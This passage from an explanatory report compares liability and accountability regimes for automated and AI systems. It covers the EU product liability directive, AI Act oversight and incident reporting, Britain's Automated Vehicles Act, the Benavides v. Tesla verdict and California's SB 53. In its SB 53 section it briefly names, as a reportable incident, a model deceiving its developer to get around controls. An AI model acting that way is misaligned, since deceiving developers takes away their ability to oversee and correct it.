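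| The defect arose after the sale | This is no defence if the defect comes from software, updates or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control |
| The manufacturer holds the evidence | A court can order disclosure once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible |
| The system is too complex to explain | A court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if proof is excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely |
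| Somebody else was also at fault | The manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same, unless the victim was at fault |

The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A manufacturer can rebut all the presumptions, and it can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, judged by the most advanced knowledge available rather than its own. Member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of product.

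The directive's introductory text rejects Matthias's conclusion, at least about who pays. It says a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". The victim does not have to show that anyone could have predicted the particular action. The text also treats a machine user's lapse of concentration as foreseeable, so a manufacturer whose design depends on constant attention could not simply blame the user for losing focus.

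A manufacturer can also lose a case because of poor records. A court must presume that a product is defective if the manufacturer does not disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, or if the product lacks a means of logging its operation that EU or national law requires. These rules give manufacturers a financial reason to keep some of the records that accident investigators need, but do not require them to record who approved a version.

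If the resin plant were in the EU, the burned driver could sue the supplier. The supplier could not argue that the defect arose after the sale, because its own pipeline had installed the new version. The resin company could not use the directive to recover the cost of its vessel, because only natural persons can claim and the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to other property, and loss of data not used for work. Discrimination and purely financial losses do not qualify by themselves, so someone wrongly refused benefits by a welfare agency's software would need to claim under a different law.

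The new rules cover products that manufacturers place on the market from 9 December 2026, after the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the original text, which implied a start one day later. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Member states must write the directive into their own law by 9 December, and many were late in preparing. In the summer of 2026, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that three countries had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had draft laws, and five had made no known public progress.

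In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue for negligence. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that a fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it expected to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). It formally withdrew the proposal that October. A person who wants to sue the company that used an AI system, rather than its manufacturer, therefore still depends mostly on national law.

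### Oversight and reporting under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies to supervise systems classed as high-risk and to report serious incidents, including some breaches of fundamental rights. It does not provide compensation for victims.

Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output, stop them, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is close to Jarmak's principle of matching responsibility to control. A hospital that made a junior doctor responsible for a program the doctor could not overrule would probably breach Article 26.

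These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure.
- **2 August 2028** for systems that are products, or safety components of products, covered by certain other EU laws. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL gives medical devices as an example.

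Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority. The provider generally has 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. It must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The European Commission names accountability as one of the purposes of these reports.

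The start date for the reporting duty is less clear. The Commission originally gave August 2026, and the amendment did not postpone Article 73, which contains the duty. However, the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The duty will therefore probably have little practical effect until those rules apply.

The AI Act mostly leaves cars and aircraft to their own safety laws, and the 2026 amendment did the same for machinery. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must add equivalent requirements, including incident reporting, to the machinery rules. Those rules will therefore set the duties of industrial robot manufacturers.

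### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 identifies who answers for a self-driving vehicle before it goes on the road. To qualify as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally while nobody controls it or monitors it with a view to intervening immediately. The government must also publish safety principles that aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. The Act divides responsibility among three parties:

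- The **authorised self-driving entity**, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving test.
- A **licensed operator** detects and deals with problems on journeys where nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to drive, such as a driverless taxi ride.
- The **user-in-charge** sits where they could take control while the vehicle drives itself.

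The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how the vehicle drives itself. If the car runs a red light, the regulator deals with the authorised entity. The immunity does not cover a user who deliberately interferes with the system. It also ends if the vehicle asks the user to take over and the time allowed for the handover runs out. Users remain responsible for matters such as insurance, the car's condition, and being fit to drive.

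This immunity would prevent some people from becoming liability sinks, but it would not have helped Vasquez. Her job was to monitor the road and intervene, so her car was not self-driving in the Act's sense. Cars with driver-assistance systems that require constant supervision are not self-driving in that sense either, so the drivers whom Bainbridge's argument describes best get no immunity.

The Act also makes it an offence for an authorised entity or operator to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false safety information. The offence is more serious if this leads to death or serious injury. Regulators can fine a company or order it to correct a problem, and government inspectors can investigate incidents without assigning blame. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 still governs compensation, and an insurer that has paid a victim can try to recover the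 money from whoever was responsible.

Britain is bringing the 2024 Act into force in stages. In June 2025 the Department for Transport announced that companies could pilot taxi- and bus-like services without a safety driver from spring 2026. It planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The United States has no comparable national law, so juries often decide how to divide responsibility between drivers and manufacturers. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went past a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The collision killed her and badly injured him.

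Tesla blamed the driver, McGee. That argument had worked in an earlier trial about a driver who had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, but Benavides was not driving. The judge let the main defect claims go to a jury, which divided the fault between Tesla and McGee in August 2025.

| | Share of fault | Compensation | Punitive damages |
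|---|---|---|---|
| McGee | 67% | Settled with the victims before the trial | None |
| Tesla | 33% | About $43 million of a total of about $129 million | $200 million |

Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial (Electrek, 2026). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, concluding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending.

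Most of the money at stake in the appeal is punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia argue that excessive awards deter useful innovation. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they want the court to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages if it does not overturn the verdict. Three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages would be about $128 million.

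Although McGee bore the larger share of the fault, the jury could still find that the manufacturer's conduct was worse than ordinary carelessness and deserved punishment. The appeal court has to decide whether the evidence and Florida law support that finding.

Because McGee was a third party, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would have owed the victims full compensation under the EU directive if a court had found the car defective. The manufacturer could then have sought a contribution from McGee. But the directive does not provide for punitive damages, and national law sets the amount of compensation.

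The trial made Tesla answer questions in public, but the victims' lawyers had to work hard to get the evidence. Tesla had said it did not have certain crash data, but an expert working for the victims recovered it. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* reports that Tesla called this an honest mistake. The judge imposed sanctions in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek. The jury still returned only percentages and amounts of money, with no written reasons that an engineer could use to improve the system.

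### Reporting without compensation

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, has required developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control over a model that results in death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that significantly increases catastrophic risk.

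Large developers must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, but an injured person cannot sue for it. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so a victim may never learn what a company told the state, although the office can publish anonymised summaries. The law applies only to models trained with enormous computing power, so it would not cover a program that controls a plant's valves.

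At the federal level, the main commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with President Trump in September. An auditor could become a useful forum in Bovens's sense if it can ask difficult questions and a poor answer has consequences. But a company that misses the deadline breaks no law, and the companies must choose their auditors before the minimum standards are due.

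### Payment and explanation

| Regime | Does the victim get paid? | Does the organisation have to explain itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence claim | If the victim proves fault | In court, if the case gets that far |
| EU product liability directive | Yes, for covered damage from a defect | To the court, if the claim is plausible |
| EU AI Act | No | To a regulator, after a serious incident with a high-risk system |
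| British vehicle Acts of 2018 and 2024 | Yes, from the insurer | To regulators and inspectors, once the 2024 Act is fully in force |
| Benavides v. Tesla | Tesla's share depends on the appeal | Yes, at a public trial |
| SB 53 | No | To the state, mostly in confidence |
| White House accord | No | To auditors, voluntarily |

The laws that most reliably compensate victims tend to require the least explanation of what went wrong. A British insurer can pay an injured pedestrian without finding out why the car failed to detect them. Much of the system's appeal is that the pedestrian does not have to wait for the answer. Britain therefore needs a separate law to make the manufacturer explain the failure.

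Lawsuits that could force a company to explain a failure often end before trial. In 2018 a Tesla using Autopilot crashed on a San Francisco Bay Area highway, killing an Apple engineer. Fortune's *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* (2024) reports that Tesla settled with the family for an undisclosed sum one day before the trial. In 2025, about a month before another trial, Tesla reached a confidential settlement with the family of Jovani Maldonado, a 15-year-old who died when a Tesla on Autopilot hit his father's car. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Another Fatal Crash Lawsuit Ahead of Jury Trial* (2025) also reports that Tesla won two California trials over Autopilot crashes in 2023, so it does not settle every case.

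A settlement can leave a claim against a manufacturer undecided, as happened in the Mendoza case. In February 2023 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck at about 70 mph. The crash killed the Tesla's driver, Genesis Mendoza Martinez, and seriously injured his brother. The family argued that Tesla had misled Mendoza about what Autopilot could do. A judge found the name "plausibly misleading" and allowed that claim to proceed, so a jury might have heard evidence about Tesla's public statements. Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* reports that Tesla settled in 2026 on confidential terms, before a jury could decide whether it had misled Mendoza.

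A company may settle in this way to avoid the cost of a trial or the risk of a large award, even if it believes its product was safe. Electrek therefore goes too far in calling such settlements an admission. Families also have good reasons to settle, because a trial is slow and they may lose. The Benavides case was still on appeal more than seven years after the crash.

When a claim settles, the public loses more than the two parties do, because other drivers, engineers and regulators might have learned from the evidence. The EU directive requires member states to publish final judgments from their appeal courts, but a settled claim produces no judgment. A regulator can still question the company after a victim has given up the right to do so in court. Uber settled quickly with Herzberg's family, but the public still learned about the software's one-second delay because the NTSB continued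 its investigation.
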